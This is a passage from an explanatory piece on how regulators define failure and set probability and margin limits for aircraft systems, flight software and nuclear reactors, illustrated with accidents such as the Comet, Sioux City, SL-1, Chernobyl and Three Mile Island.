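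The accident also discredited the test that required designers to show that an aircraft could keep flying with a reverser deployed, because the 767 could not. The 2024 rule keeps that option but also lets manufacturers assume that the aircraft would be lost and show that deployment is extremely improbable. One consultancy objected, citing three recent deployments. The FAA replied that these had been false alarms or lock failures in which the reverser never opened. After the comment period closed, a reverser did deploy in flight on a FedEx MD-11, although the aircraft's maker had relied on calculated reliability for only part of the range of flight conditions.

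Manufacturers must now eliminate latent failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, or, where that is impractical, keep the time they go unnoticed as short as possible. They are excused if the system would meet its probability limits, and the ban on single failures, even with the latent failure already present. The strictest requirements apply when two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. On top of the 10⁻⁹ limit, the manufacturer must show that:

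- it is impractical to add further protection, such as a third lock;
- once the hidden failure is present, the remaining risk of catastrophe is no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour;
- the probability that the hidden failure is present is no more than 1 in 1,000.

Suppose a reverser has two locks, each of which fails once in a million hours, and the aircraft crashes if both fail. The first lock can fail without anyone noticing, while a failure of the second is obvious at once. Mechanics inspect the first lock at fixed intervals. The probability that it has failed by the end of an interval is roughly its failure rate multiplied by the length of the interval. The average probability over the interval is half that, as with the standby pump.

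| Requirement | Limit | Inspection every 500 hours | Inspection every 4,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the hidden failure is present just before inspection | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000: passes | 1 in 250: fails |
| Risk per hour once it is present | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶: passes | 10⁻⁶: passes |
| Average risk per hour | 10⁻⁹ | 0.25 × 10⁻⁹: passes | 2 × 10⁻⁹: over the limit |

With a 4,000-hour interval, the design exceeds both the old and new limits. At 1,500 hours, the average risk is 0.75 × 10⁻⁹, which meets the old limit, but the probability of a hidden failure reaches 1.5 in 1,000, which exceeds the new one. The longest interval that meets both limits is 1,000 hours.

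The new rule's limit on the remaining risk rules out a different kind of design. For example, a first lock might fail only once in 100 million hours and be inspected every 1,000 hours, while a second lock fails once in 10,000 hours. The average risk is 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, comfortably within the limit on average risk. But passengers on an aircraft whose first lock has failed face a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe every hour, which the average hides because so few aircraft are in that state.

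All of this depends on somebody doing the inspections. In January 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed off California, killing all 88 people aboard, after poor lubrication had let a critical part of its tail controls wear out. When a safety assessment relies on an inspection, the manufacturer must now, if necessary, include that inspection in the aircraft's airworthiness limitations, which list mandatory maintenance.

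### Jammed controls and burst engines

For some failures, no one can supply a believable probability. Manufacturers have generally been unable to show that jams in the flight controls are extremely improbable, except during a very short period before landing. Under the rule, they must therefore assume that a jam happens, in any position the control normally reaches, and show that the aircraft can still fly and land. Any further failures that would then be fatal must have a combined probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. Just before touchdown, the pilots would have no height or time to recover from a jam, so the manufacturer must instead minimise the risk of one as far as is practical.

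Engine bursts are harder to survive. The discs in a jet engine spin so fast that if one breaks, the pieces can go through the casing. In 1989 a fan disc burst in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10. The damage drained all three of the plane's hydraulic systems, which made it a common-cause failure. The crew steered with the remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, but 112 of the 296 people on board died.

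A burst engine disc can destroy an aircraft on its own, and no practical casing would be certain to stop the pieces. The FAA exempts uncontained bursts from both the ban on single failures and the probability limits, because ordinary jet airliners could hardly comply with the ban otherwise. It relies instead on separate requirements for engines and for the aircraft around them. Engine makers have to show that the casing can hold a broken blade, and they set a life after which airlines must scrap each critical disc. Aircraft designers must take precautions to minimise the hazard if a disc still bursts, such as routing vital pipes and cables away from the likely paths of the pieces, or separating duplicate systems so that one piece cannot cut them all.

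The FAA's separate guidance on bursts accepts no more than a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe once a third of a disc has flown out. That is far higher than the main rule allows, and it is tolerable only because bursts are rare, mostly because the discs are well made. Pratt & Whitney, an engine maker, wanted the exemption to cover other engine parts that the engine standards already exempt. The FAA refused because those standards do not address what a failure would do to the aircraft.

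### Strength and cracks

The probability rule does not apply to the aircraft's structure, for which designers use a fixed safety factor. They start with the limit load, the heaviest they expect in service, and usually multiply it by 1.5 to get the ultimate load. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent bending, and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without breaking. If a wing's limit load comes from a manoeuvre at 2.5 times the force of gravity, its ultimate load corresponds to 3.75 times. The factor allows for heavier loads and weaker metal than expected, without designers having to calculate β as bridge engineers do.

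A strong structure can still crack. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, went into service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up near Elba, killing 35 people, and in April another broke up near Naples, killing 21. Investigators put a third Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure to imitate flights. The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including those the aircraft had already made. The Comets lost near Elba and Naples had made about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights.

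De Havilland had tested for fatigue, and one section of fuselage had survived more than 15,000 cycles of pressure. But engineers had earlier loaded the same section to about twice the normal cabin pressure to prove its strength. This had stretched the metal at the points of greatest stress and made it more resistant to cracking than the metal in passenger aircraft, so the fatigue test was not a reliable guide to how long those aircraft would last.

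After the Comet, designers put more effort into structures that could survive the failure of one part, and in 1978 the FAA made damage tolerance its normal requirement. Under this approach, engineers assume that cracks will exist and calculate how fast they grow. Suppose inspectors can first detect a crack after 20,000 flights, and after 32,000 the crack would leave the structure too weak to carry its required loads. An inspection every 4,000 flights gives them about three chances to find it. A growing crack is a kind of latent failure, and as with the reverser's first lock, safety depends on how long the failure can go undetected.

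Some systems reduce the load on an aircraft's structure, such as controls that ease the bending of a wing in gusts. If the system fails, the wing has to carry more. The FAA first proposed a safety factor of 1.5 for the moment of failure, however unlikely the failure was, but then accepted Europe's sliding scale, which lowers the factor for less likely failures. The factor stays at 1.5 for failures more likely than 10⁻⁵ and falls to 1.25 at 10⁻⁹, so for a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁷ it is 1.375. For the rest of the flight, the factor can fall as low as 1.0, which leaves no margin above the limit load, but only if the aircraft is very unlikely to be flying with the system failed. The crew must receive an indication whenever the factor is below 1.25.

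### Software without a failure rate

Software does not wear out or crack, so if a program fails, someone made a mistake in it or in its requirements. The mistake has been there since the first flight, but it causes a failure only when the program receives certain inputs. Spare computers running the same program will probably fail in the same way on those inputs, so β in the formula for the two pumps would be close to 1.

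Engineers find design errors in simple equipment by testing everything it can do. The FAA accepts that this may be impossible or impractical for complex systems. For example, a program that reads four sensors, each with 65,536 possible values, has about 18 billion billion possible combinations of inputs. Testing them all at a million a second would take more than 500,000 years, even if earlier inputs had no effect on the program's output.

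Manufacturers use development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors, and they do more of it where a malfunction would do more harm. The usual standard for software is DO-178C, from the American industry body RTCA. Its five levels match the severity of the failure conditions. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, and developers must meet 71 objectives, many of which require independent checks. Level D, for software whose failure would have minor effects, has 26 objectives, and Level E, for software whose failure would not affect safety, has none.

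Much of the work is tracing code to written requirements and testing it against them (a later section explains why this fits machine learning badly). At level A, testers must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a warning sounds when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, they need one test with the aircraft low and its wheels up, one with it high and its wheels up, and one with it low and its wheels down. The warning must sound in the first test and stay silent in the other two.

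Meeting all 71 objectives does not establish a failure rate for a program. The level describes how carefully people built and checked the program, so level A does not mean a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. When a manufacturer calculates that the loss of a computerised control system is extremely improbable, the figure normally covers hardware failures. For the software, the manufacturer relies on development assurance instead of a number.

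### Three billion hours

It is natural to ask why nobody simply measures the rate. Suppose that a program fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need a run of successes so long that a program with failure rate p would manage it no more than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). The top of this fraction is almost exactly −3, and for small p the bottom is very nearly −p, so

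n ≈ 3/p.

Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years with 1,000 test aircraft flying day and night. The test conditions would have to match real service, and the developers would have to start again if they changed the program after a failure.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), and also argued against two ways around the problem. If developers fixed each error they found and extrapolated from the falling failure rate, reaching such tiny rates would still take impractically long. Developers could also have separate teams write different versions of the program, expecting that the versions would rarely fail together. But when John Knight and Nancy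 Leveson ran 27 independently written versions through a million tests in an earlier experiment, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Beyond that one result, it is hard to show that separate versions share few enough failures. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, the pair easily meets the limit. But if one failure in 1,000 is shared, the pair fails together about once in 100 million hours, ten times the rate the limit allows. To meet the limit, no more than about one failure in 10,000 can be shared. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating this takes about 30,000 failures of one version with none shared by the other, which at 100,000 hours per failure is again 3 billion hours.

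In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini approached the question through what an assessor is entitled to believe. Someone who starts with almost no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for t hours without failing, should put the probability that it survives another s hours at about

t ÷ (t + s).

The program therefore has only an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. After 10,000 hours without failure, the probability that it survives another billion is about 1 in 100,000. An assessor who starts with a higher opinion of the program can reach a higher probability, but then most of the confidence comes from that opinion rather than from the test. Littlewood and Strigini thought that careful development, the record of similar programs and mathematical proof all help to justify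 such an opinion, but that none of them can close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Neither paper shows that flight software is unsafe. A program could well meet the 10⁻⁹ target even if no one can demonstrate it. Airline service eventually provides far more hours than any test programme, but even 300 million hours without a software catastrophe would only support a claim of at most one per 100 million hours, and that evidence would come from flights carrying passengers.

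## When is a chain reaction out of control?

A nuclear chain reaction has two fairly exact physical boundaries, whereas engineers can only estimate how often most parts of a bridge or an aircraft will fail. The reaction grows above the first boundary and grows too fast for anyone to control above the second, which is less than 1% higher. Many of the rules for reactors exist to keep them away from the second boundary, and the rules for stored fuel keep it well below the first.

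### Counting neutrons

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these split more nuclei, and the rest leak out or are absorbed without splitting one. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons produced divided by the number that are absorbed or leak out.

If k is below 1, the fuel is subcritical and a chain reaction dies away. If k is exactly 1, the fuel is critical and the reaction continues at a steady rate. If k is above 1, the fuel is supercritical and the reaction grows. Every reactor running at steady power is critical, whether at 1% of full power or 100%, so the word doesn't mean that the reactor is in danger. To raise the power, operators make the reactor very slightly supercritical for a while and then bring k back to 1.

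Engineers usually describe changes in terms of reactivity, which is

(k − 1) ÷ k.

Reactivity is about 0.1% at k = 1.001 and negative in a subcritical reactor. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them in lowers reactivity and pulling them out raises it. Many reactors also have boron, another absorber, dissolved in their cooling water.

### Why anyone can control a reactor

Suppose that k is 1.001 and that each neutron lasts 0.0001 seconds before it causes another fission or is lost. There are 10,000 generations in a second, so in that time power grows by a factor of

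1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000.

No operator could respond to that, and neither could a motor pulling metal rods.

Reactors are controllable because a few neutrons arrive late. When uranium-235 splits, about 0.65% of the neutrons come not from the fission itself but from the later decay of its fragments, on average about 13 seconds afterwards. These delayed neutrons are rare, but they are so slow that they raise the average time between generations to about

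0.0065 × 13 = 0.085 seconds.

At k = 1.001, power takes about 1,000 generations, or 85 seconds, to grow 2.7 times. That figure simplifies by averaging the delays. Treating the faster and slower fragments separately gives nearly a minute, which is still enough time to act.

The protection weakens as k rises. These figures use the same neutron lifetime and assume that nothing else in the reactor changes:

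| k | Time for power to grow 2.7 times |
|---|---|
| 1.001 | 55 seconds |
| 1.003 | 7 seconds |
| 1.005 | 1.3 seconds |
| 1.0075 | 0.09 seconds |

Between the last two rows, k passes 1 ÷ 0.9935, or about 1.0065. At that value the reactor is prompt critical, meaning that the prompt neutrons, which make up 99.35% of the total, can sustain the reaction without the delayed ones. Above it, the growth depends on the lifetime of prompt neutrons, which is a fraction of a millisecond.

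An old core becomes prompt critical at a lower k than a new one. Fuel that has spent years in a reactor contains plutonium-239, and the fraction of its neutrons that are delayed is only about a third of that for uranium-235.

### From physics to rules

The first line of protection is a reactor whose reaction weakens as it heats up, without relying on a sensor, signal or operator. Uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons as soon as the fuel gets hotter. In most power reactors, the cooling water also slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium, so the reaction weakens when the water expands or boils. Criterion 11 of the US design criteria in *10 CFR 50 App A* requires the combined prompt feedback to counteract a rapid increase in reactivity whenever the reactor is operating at power.

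A reactor that loses reactivity when it warms gains reactivity when it cools. A burst steam pipe, for example, can raise k by drawing heat out of the cooling water. Designers therefore also need a shutdown margin, the amount by which the reactor would be subcritical with its control rods in. They calculate it assuming that the strongest rod is stuck outside the core. If all the rods together bring k down to 0.96, but the strongest accounts for 0.025 of the reduction, designers use a k of 0.985 to calculate the margin.

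Rods can also fail together, so the US criteria require two independent systems for controlling reactivity, based on different principles. One uses rods and the other usually uses boron in the water. This is diversity, as with the wall behind the vessel's pumps, and it means that a bent guide tube that jams a rod has no effect on the boron. Boron works more slowly, though, so it can't fully replace the rods in a fast accident.

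Another criterion, number 28, limits how much reactivity an accident can add and how quickly. In a rod ejection, for example, the housing around a control rod breaks and the pressure inside the reactor shoots the rod out in about a tenth of a second. If removing the rod adds more than 0.65% reactivity, the core goes prompt critical before any safety system can act. The fuel then heats up, which ends the power surge within milliseconds. Designers limit the damage in advance by restricting how far operators may insert each rod while the reactor is at power, because ejecting a rod that is barely in the core adds little reactivity.

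The damage then depends on how much energy the surge has put into the fuel. Too much melts the fuel or breaks it up, and hot fragments flash the water into steam. American guidance from 1974 set a ceiling of 280 calories per gram of fuel. Later study of the tests behind it suggested that this was too high, and guidance from 2020 uses 230 as the limit for keeping the core in a shape that water can cool. The metal tube around the fuel can split at much lower energies. In 1993 a heavily used, corroded fuel rod failed at about 30 calories per gram in CABRI, a French test reactor, and the limits for splitting now depend on the condition of the metal. For the reactor as a whole, *Nuclear Design*, part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instructions to its reviewers, requires that such accidents not significantly damage the boundary that holds the coolant or impair cooling of the core.

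The United States may soon loosen these rules. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule, would remove the explicit requirement to evaluate rod ejections and rod drops, and let applicants propose a different accident for testing their reactivity controls. It would also let them depart from the design criteria without a formal exemption. The argument for this is that some new reactors may not have rods that can be ejected. When the agency issued the proposal on July 1, 2026, NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the aim was "optionality", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. But reviewers would lose the fixed test that a named accident gives them, and would first have to judge whether the accident an applicant chose was severe enough. The change was apparently still pending in October 2026, when ExecutiveGov's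 *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described a different measure as the first major one completed under the same presidential order.

### Fuel that must never be critical

Stored fuel must not sustain a chain reaction, so its failure boundary is k = 1. *Criticality accident requirements*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), sets a lower usual limit of 0.95 for racks of fresh fuel, even if they hold the most reactive fuel allowed and are full of water without boron. The calculation must allow enough margin for uncertainty to give 95% confidence that at least 95% of the possible values are within the limit.

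A gap of 0.05 below k = 1 is a larger margin than it looks, because a small error in k matters far more close to 1. In subcritical fuel, one stray neutron starts a chain that averages 1 ÷ (1 − k) neutrons in total before it dies out, which is 20 neutrons when k is 0.95, 50 at 0.98 and 1,000 at 0.999.

Fresh fuel can sometimes be more reactive in a thin fluid, such as mist or foam, than when flooded with water, and the limit for that case is 0.98. For spent fuel, a plant may rely on boron in the pool to keep k at or below 0.95, but k must be less than 1 without the boron. The operator can skip the fresh-fuel calculations if the design or the plant's procedures prevent flooding and misting. Otherwise it has to assume the water is there, however unlikely that is, much as a bridge designer removes a column from the model without considering what might destroy it.

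Separate rules cover the handling and storage of spent fuel. Among them, the NRC's *Criteria for nuclear criticality safety* requires that an accidental chain reaction be impossible unless at least two unlikely and independent changes have occurred. This resembles aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic.

### When the reactor does not shut down

When something goes wrong, a reactor should shut itself down by dropping or driving all its control rods into the core. Engineers call this a scram. Some disturbances, such as the loss of the pumps that feed water to the steam generators, are likely to happen at least once in a plant's life. If one happens and the automatic shutdown fails, the result is an "anticipated transient without scram", or ATWS.

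In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, set an objective for events in which a reactor fails to scram, or shut down rapidly. The chance of such an event having serious consequences off the site should be below 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, which for a fleet of 100 reactors means less than one such accident every 100,000 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* compares the objective to a speed limit and says the commission "lacked speedometers or radar guns" to check whether reactors met it. By the 3/p rule for testing software, showing that the objective is met would take about 30 million scrams without a failure, assuming that a reactor needs one scram a year and every failed scram would be serious.

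In February 1983 the automatic shutdown failed at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. Two circuit breakers should have cut the power that held up the control rods. Either would have been enough, but both stayed closed. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 25 seconds later. Investigators discovered that the automatic shutdown had also failed three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had pressed the manual shutdown button at almost the moment it failed. Poor maintenance had affected both breakers, so this was a common-cause failure, and it had remained latent for three days.

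The rule the NRC adopted in 1984 requires reactors to have certain equipment rather than meet a calculated probability. Its current text, eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, sets different requirements for the two main types of American reactor.

A pressurised water reactor keeps the water in its core under enough pressure to stop it from boiling freely. In these reactors, separate equipment must start the emergency water supply to the steam generators and stop the turbine. This keeps heat flowing out of the core while feedback lowers the power. Plants from Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox also need a second scram system.

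A boiling water reactor makes steam in the core itself. It needs another way to insert the control rods, a system that injects boron, and one that automatically shuts off the pumps that circulate water through the core. With those pumps off, more steam bubbles form, fewer neutrons slow down, and power drops.

The backup equipment for inserting rods or feeding the steam generators must be independent of the normal shutdown system and of a different kind, but only from the sensors' output onwards. A faulty sensor could therefore give both systems a wrong reading, and a backup system for inserting rods still relies on the same rods. Even so, Raughley and Lanik, who compared the rule's results with what the NRC had expected, concluded that the rule had reduced the risk. They worked for the NRC, but they did check the outcome, which regulators do not always do.

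### SL-1, Chernobyl and Tokaimura

SL-1 was a small US Army reactor in Idaho with a design output of 3 megawatts of heat. On January 3, 1961, while it was shut down, three men were reconnecting its control rods to their drives. The job involved lifting the central rod about 4 inches, but one of the men raised it about 20 inches, for reasons nobody has established, and the reactor went prompt critical. Within milliseconds its power reached nearly 20,000 megawatts. The core partly vaporised, the water above it hit the lid hard enough to lift the whole vessel about 9 feet, and all three men died.

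SL-1 had crossed both boundaries because of one rod. Engineers afterwards required reactors to stay shut down even with their most powerful rod fully out, which SL-1 could not have done. This requirement is the stuck-rod assumption in today's shutdown margin.

At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, feedback from boiling water could speed up the chain reaction. The reactor used graphite to slow its neutrons, so the cooling water mostly absorbed them, and reactivity rose when the water boiled away. On April 26, 1986, operators were running a test at about 200 megawatts of heat, well below the planned 700, and at such low power this effect outweighed the other feedback effects. They had also pulled out nearly all the control rods to keep the reactor going. The rods still in the core were equivalent to about 8 fully inserted ones, below the minimum of 15. The operators had never been told how much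 safety depended on that minimum.

At 1:23:40 a.m. an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The control rods took about 18 seconds to go in fully. As they entered, their graphite sections pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which at first added reactivity. Soviet specialists calculated that power reached roughly 100 times its full level within about four seconds. Explosions destroyed the reactor. Two workers died that night, and 28 people died of radiation sickness in the following months.

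Engineers then modified the other reactors of this type. They put more absorber in the core, enriched the fuel, redesigned the rods, and raised the minimum number of rods kept in the core. The rods now take 12 seconds to insert fully, and a separate set of fast rods takes about 2.5. Before the accident, losing all the cooling water could have added about 4.5 times the reactivity needed for prompt criticality. The changes cut this to about 0.7 times, so losing the water still adds reactivity but should no longer be enough by itself to make the reactor prompt critical.

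On September 30, 1999, workers were preparing a uranium solution at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, that had no reactor. To save time, they mixed the solution in steel buckets and poured it into a wide tank that was not designed for it. The plant also had a tall, narrow vessel from which too many neutrons would have leaked to sustain a reaction. The tank's limit was 2.4 kilograms of uranium. The solution became critical with the seventh bucket, when the workers had poured in about 16 kilograms.

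After an initial burst, the reaction continued at low power for about 20 hours. Heat and bubbles in the solution slowed the reaction, but water in a jacket around the tank kept it going by reflecting neutrons back into the solution. Workers ended the reaction by draining the jacket, and then added boron. Two of the three men who had been preparing the solution died of radiation injuries. The government revoked the company's licence, introduced regular inspections of fuel plants and passed a law on nuclear emergencies. The physics behind the 2.4-kilogram limit did not need revising, since the limit would have prevented the accident if the workers had kept to it.

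### Why designers must exclude these accidents

At SL-1 and Chernobyl, the surge was over before any later layer of protection could do much. Defence in depth depends on each layer having time to work after the one before it fails, and a core that goes prompt critical may not leave that time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) warns that these accidents can release enough energy to destroy the fuel and the other barriers around it, so it wants designers to prevent them at the first layer, through the design of the reactor.

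IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination in the Design* (2024) groups uncontrolled reactivity accidents with the bursting of a large pressure vessel, as events that could quickly wreck the core and then the containment building around it. New designs must "practically eliminate" such events, which means showing that they are physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely (the next section explains how). The agency prefers proof of physical impossibility, but does not accept it if it depends on moving equipment or on operators. Negative feedback, which opposes a rise in power, can qualify if it holds at every combination of power, pressure and temperature. Chernobyl's reactor would not have qualified, because its feedback opposed a rise at full power but not at low power.

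However, a slug of cold or boron-free water could enter the core and add reactivity faster than the feedback from heating removes it. Preventing this takes valves, interlocks and procedures, so designers would normally have to argue that it is extremely unlikely rather than impossible. The IAEA expects an engineering case for the protection as well as a low calculated probability.

The hardest scenario begins after the core has started to melt. In some reactors the control rods melt at a lower temperature than the fuel, so they can drain out of the core while the fuel is still standing. Flooding the core is the obvious way to save it, but water without boron could restart the chain reaction.

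## How much radioactive release is unacceptable?

When a reactor shuts down, the chain reaction stops, but the fragments of split uranium nuclei keep decaying and giving off heat, at first 6% or 7% of the reactor's full power. A reactor rated at 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 200 megawatts just after shutdown and about 15 a day later. Without cooling, the core melts. The same fragments could harm people if they escaped.

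Regulators therefore define failure at several points between the fuel and the public. An operator may run a reactor with a few leaking fuel rods. Designers of a new reactor must prepare for a melted core, even though they try hard to prevent one. They must exclude any release that emergency services could not protect people from.

### Four barriers

The first barrier is the fuel itself, ceramic pellets of uranium oxide that hold most of the radioactive fragments as long as the pellets stay solid. The pellets sit in long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding, which trap the gases that seep out. The tubes stand in water inside a steel vessel, and the vessel and its pipes form the coolant circuit. The containment, a thick-walled and nearly airtight building, surrounds the circuit.

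The main threat to the cladding is a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the water escapes. When the zirconium in the cladding gets very hot, it reacts with steam and produces hydrogen and more heat. The reaction also turns the metal into a brittle oxide, so the tubes can shatter when the emergency system floods the core with cold water. US regulations in the eCFR therefore cap the temperature of the cladding at 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) and its oxidation at 17% of the original thickness. For a typical tube wall of 0.57 millimetres, the oxidation limit is about a tenth of a millimetre.

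Both limits apply to calculations. Designers assume the accident happens and must show that the emergency cooling would keep the cladding within the limits (Federal Register, 2021). A design fails if its calculated cladding temperature reaches 2,300 °F, although the cladding would not melt until about 3,300 °F and the pellets until about 5,100 °F.

A typical American licence for a pressurised water reactor allows the coolant circuit to leak up to 1 gallon a minute from an unknown source, but allows no leakage through the metal of the vessel or pipes. A leak through the metal is more serious than a dripping valve seal because it may come from a growing crack.

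Every containment building leaks a little, so the limit is a leakage rate. For large pressurised water reactors, it is commonly about 0.1% of the air inside per day at the highest pressure designers expect in an accident. Crews check this by pumping air into the building and measuring how fast the pressure falls.

The last limit is on the radiation dose a person could receive. Under US siting rules, applicants assume that a badly damaged core has released much of its radioactive material into the containment, and that the building leaks at its full permitted rate. They then calculate the dose to an imaginary person who stands at the edge of the site for the worst two hours. Doses are measured in rem, and the average American receives about 0.6 rem a year, half of it from natural sources. NRC guidance holds some accidents to doses "well within" the siting limit or "a small fraction of" it.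 *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would replace those phrases with a criterion of 10 rem. A single number is easier to check, but the old phrases made the limit stricter for some accidents than for others.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the first three barriers. The pumps that fed its steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve on the coolant circuit opened to let out pressure, then stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators believed that it had closed. Water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. Another instrument made the circuit appear too full, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted.

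The containment largely worked. Hydrogen from the cladding burned inside it about ten hours after the accident began, but the pressure reached only about half of what the building was designed to withstand. Some radioactive water flowed through pipes into a neighbouring building, and gas escaped from there. The NRC later estimated that the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average of 1 millirem (a thousandth of a rem) each. Someone who stayed at the site boundary throughout would have received less than 100 millirem.

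The reactor never ran again, and cleaning it up cost about $1 billion. The release posed very little threat to public health. Nobody could be sure of that at the time, and two days into the accident the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave.

### Discharges on an ordinary day

Nuclear plants also deliberately release small amounts of radioactive gas and water through stacks and pipes that operators monitor. The limit for a member of the public is 100 millirem a year, according to Boston 25 News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice*. The highest dose that anyone outside the plant could have received from the Three Mile Island accident was below that limit.

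The proposed accident criterion of 10 rem is 100 times the yearly limit for discharges. The higher figure is defensible only because such an accident should almost never happen, whereas discharges happen every year. Exceeding a discharge limit is also a failure, but usually a minor one, closer to a sagging bridge deck than to a collapse.

### From normal operation to a melted core

The IAEA extends this principle into a scale of "plant states". Common states must have little or no effect on the public, and states with serious effects must be very rare.

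| Plant state | Example or frequency | What the IAEA permits |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Running at power, refuelling | Doses within the limits and as low as reasonably achievable |
| Anticipated operational occurrence | Expected at least once in the plant's life | No significant damage to safety equipment, no escalation to an accident |
| Design basis accident | Typically less than once in 100 reactor-years | No or only minor effects, and no need for protective action off site |
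| Design extension condition without serious fuel damage | Loss of all mains and emergency AC power, or a failed scram after a common fault | Often the same dose limits as for a design basis accident |
| Design extension condition with a melted core | For new plants, core damage typically less than once in 100,000 reactor-years | Protective action off site, if it is limited in area and duration and there is time to take it |

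A design extension condition is an accident worse than the design basis that designers must still plan for. They may analyse it more realistically than a design basis accident, for which they must make unfavourable assumptions throughout, and they may use equipment of a lower safety class. The rules are presumably looser because a plant that met the strictest ones after several failures at once would be very expensive. Countries differ on whether very rare single faults count as design basis accidents or design extension conditions.

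In the last row, designers must assume that the core melts, even if they calculate that this is extremely rare, and design the containment to survive it. The containment's cooling and power supplies should be separate, as far as practicable, from those meant to keep the core from melting. If the pressure still climbs, operators may vent the containment as a last resort, but the venting must not cause the kind of release that the design is meant to exclude.

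### When evacuation would come too late

The IAEA distinguishes two kinds of unacceptable release. A release is "early" if people off site need protection but the authorities probably could not provide it fully in time. A release is "large" if protective action limited in time and area would not be enough to protect people and the environment.

Suppose a plume would reach a town four hours after the first warning. The release is early if evacuating everyone takes six hours, but not if it takes three. An early release might still not be large, if residents could safely return after a few days. A slow leak could give everyone time to leave and still be large because it contaminated farmland for decades.

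These definitions are closely tied to the harm that matters. They also mean that a release can become unacceptable without any change to the reactor, for instance if the town doubles in size or its only bridge closes. This may be awkward for engineers who want a fixed design target.

The IAEA's standards do not define an early or large release by a number, either in rem or as a quantity of radioactive material. Some countries define an early release separately for each site, according to how quickly people there could act. Others define a large release as one far beyond what they would accept from a melted core. Still others limit the release itself and set targets for how often the core may be damaged. A design that satisfies one regulator may therefore need further analysis or equipment to satisfy another.

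### How to eliminate an accident in practice

The IAEA requires the practical elimination of any sequence of events that could cause an early or large release. Designers begin by listing these sequences. They work from the top down, as in a fault tree, by asking what could break or bypass the containment. They also work from the bottom up, as in an FMEA, taking each sequence that could lead to a severe accident and asking what it would do to the containment. They have to cover every building that holds fuel and every mode of operation, including refuelling, when the containment may be open.

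The list can be very long, so designers group the sequences. The IAEA suggests five types:

| Type of sequence | Example | A possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden core damage that also breaks the containment | The reactor vessel bursts | Sound steel, regular inspection |
| Early containment failure after melting begins | Molten fuel sprays out under high pressure | Valves that lower the pressure first |
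| Late containment failure | Molten fuel eats through the concrete floor | A cooled basin to catch it |
| Containment bypass | Coolant escapes through a connected system outside | Valves that isolate the system |
| Serious fuel damage in a storage pool | The pool loses its water | A pool that cannot drain below the fuel |

Designers can often slow or stop a late failure. If they show that their equipment would do so reliably, they may take the sequence off the list and treat it as one to manage rather than eliminate.

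Next, designers choose safeguards, which should use proven technology and leave a margin for poorly understood processes, such as the behaviour of molten fuel. They also have to consider whether a safeguard could cause trouble by working at the wrong moment. A valve that lowers the pressure during a meltdown would cause a loss of coolant if it opened during normal operation, which is one reason operators, rather than an automatic system, generally control it in pressurised water reactors. The IAEA wants few actions left to operators, and expects designers to check that operators would have the information, training and time to carry them out. If a safeguard depends on electricity or cooling water, that supply must be as reliable as the safeguard itself.

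Finally, the designers must show that each type of sequence is impossible or extremely unlikely. For a high-pressure spray of molten fuel, which of the two they can show depends on the reactor. In a pressurised heavy water reactor, the fuel sits in hundreds of separate pressure tubes, which would burst from the heat and release the pressure before much of the core melted, so the IAEA accepts that such a spray is impossible. An ordinary pressurised water reactor has one thick vessel that could stay under pressure while the core melts, so its designers must show that a spray is extremely unlikely. They need special valves, a calculation showing that the valves would lower the pressure soon enough, and an estimate of how reliably the valves and the operators would work.

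If a reactor vessel burst, no later layer of protection would help, so the safety case has to rest on the vessel itself. The vessel needs well-chosen steel, as few flaws as possible, tolerance of the flaws that remain, and inspections throughout its life. Statistics on past vessel failures are not enough, but designers can also calculate how cracks might grow, a method similar to the damage tolerance approach in aircraft.

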